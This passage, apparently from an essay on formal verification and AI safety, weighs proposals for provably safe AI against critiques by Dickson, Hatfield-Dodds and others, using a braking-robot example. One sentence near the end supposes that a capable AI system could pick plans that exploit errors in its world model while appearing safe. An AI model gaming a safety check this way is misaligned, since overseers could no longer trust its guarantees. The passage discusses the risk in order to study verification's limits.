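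This reply depends on the list of assumptions being complete. Nobody had listed the assumptions that Verdi's stack is large enough or that a PowerPC instruction has room for any number. A model can omit a feature of the machine by accident, and no theorem proved within the model will reveal the omission. Fetzer's argument is therefore a good reason to keep testing verified programs on real machines, though it is a weak one for giving up on proofs.

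### Proving AI systems safe in a model of the world

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from computers to everything an AI system might affect. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a family of proposals that each have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may instead be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

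To trust a proof about an ordinary program, people have to trust a model of a processor, which engineers designed to follow written rules. A proof about the weather or the human body would need a model of something nobody designed that way. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, people couldn't collect enough accurate data about the initial state of the world to derive strong guarantees. He finds it puzzling that advocates mostly don't address these limits, which engineers have known about for decades.

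A proof about a robot's control program can depend on assumptions about the physical world. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at speed v and brakes with deceleration b, so it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 2 metres per second, with b = 4 metres per second squared, that distance is half a metre. One can prove that a robot which always starts to brake at that distance never hits the wall. On a wet floor, where b may be only 1, the robot needs 2 metres and crashes. The proof is still correct, but it assumed that b was 4.

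The world model doesn't have to be exact, however. The developers could prove the theorem for every b of at least 1, and the robot would be safe on both floors if it began to brake at 2 metres. seL4's developers similarly let parts of the hardware model behave arbitrarily, so that the proof would depend on fewer assumptions. A model with wide enough margins can be true even if nobody knows the details, so Dickson's point about inaccurate data isn't decisive for a robot and a wall. But wide margins make the robot slower, and for many harms nobody knows how wide the margins would have to be.

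Biology is probably the hardest case. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says that the biological models some proposals need would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and he says an adequate model would also need quantum chemistry. A model loose enough to cover everything scientists don't know would have to treat almost any molecule as possibly harmful, so no useful system could be proved safe in it. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

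Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered Dickson in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agrees with most of the specific points but draws different conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. His prediction about mathematics has held up well, since AI systems now write proofs of millions of lines. But Dickson's main objections are about the world model, which a better prover doesn't make more accurate. More powerful adversaries make guarantees more desirable but no easier to get. Guarantees may even become harder to get, because a capable AI system that searches for plans that are safe according to the model could end up choosing ones that exploit the model's errors.

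The physicist Max Tegmark gives a more modest example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. A neural network had learned to add numbers, but nobody knew what method it used. An automatic tool extracted the method as Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but argues from it that guarantees for AI aren't impossible and that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits. Addition needs no model of the physical world, so the example avoids Dickson's objection but doesn't show that anyone could prove a claim about an AI system's effects on people.

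How much of the world a proof has to model depends on what it is supposed to guarantee. To prove that an AI system's program can't write to another program's memory, people need a model of the computer. seL4's developers have proved guarantees of this kind. To prove that a robot arm never exceeds a certain speed, people also need a model of its motors and sensors, which engineers can measure. To prove that an AI system's advice never leads to someone's death, they would need a model of the people who follow it. Dickson's objections are weak against the first goal but seem overwhelming against the last.
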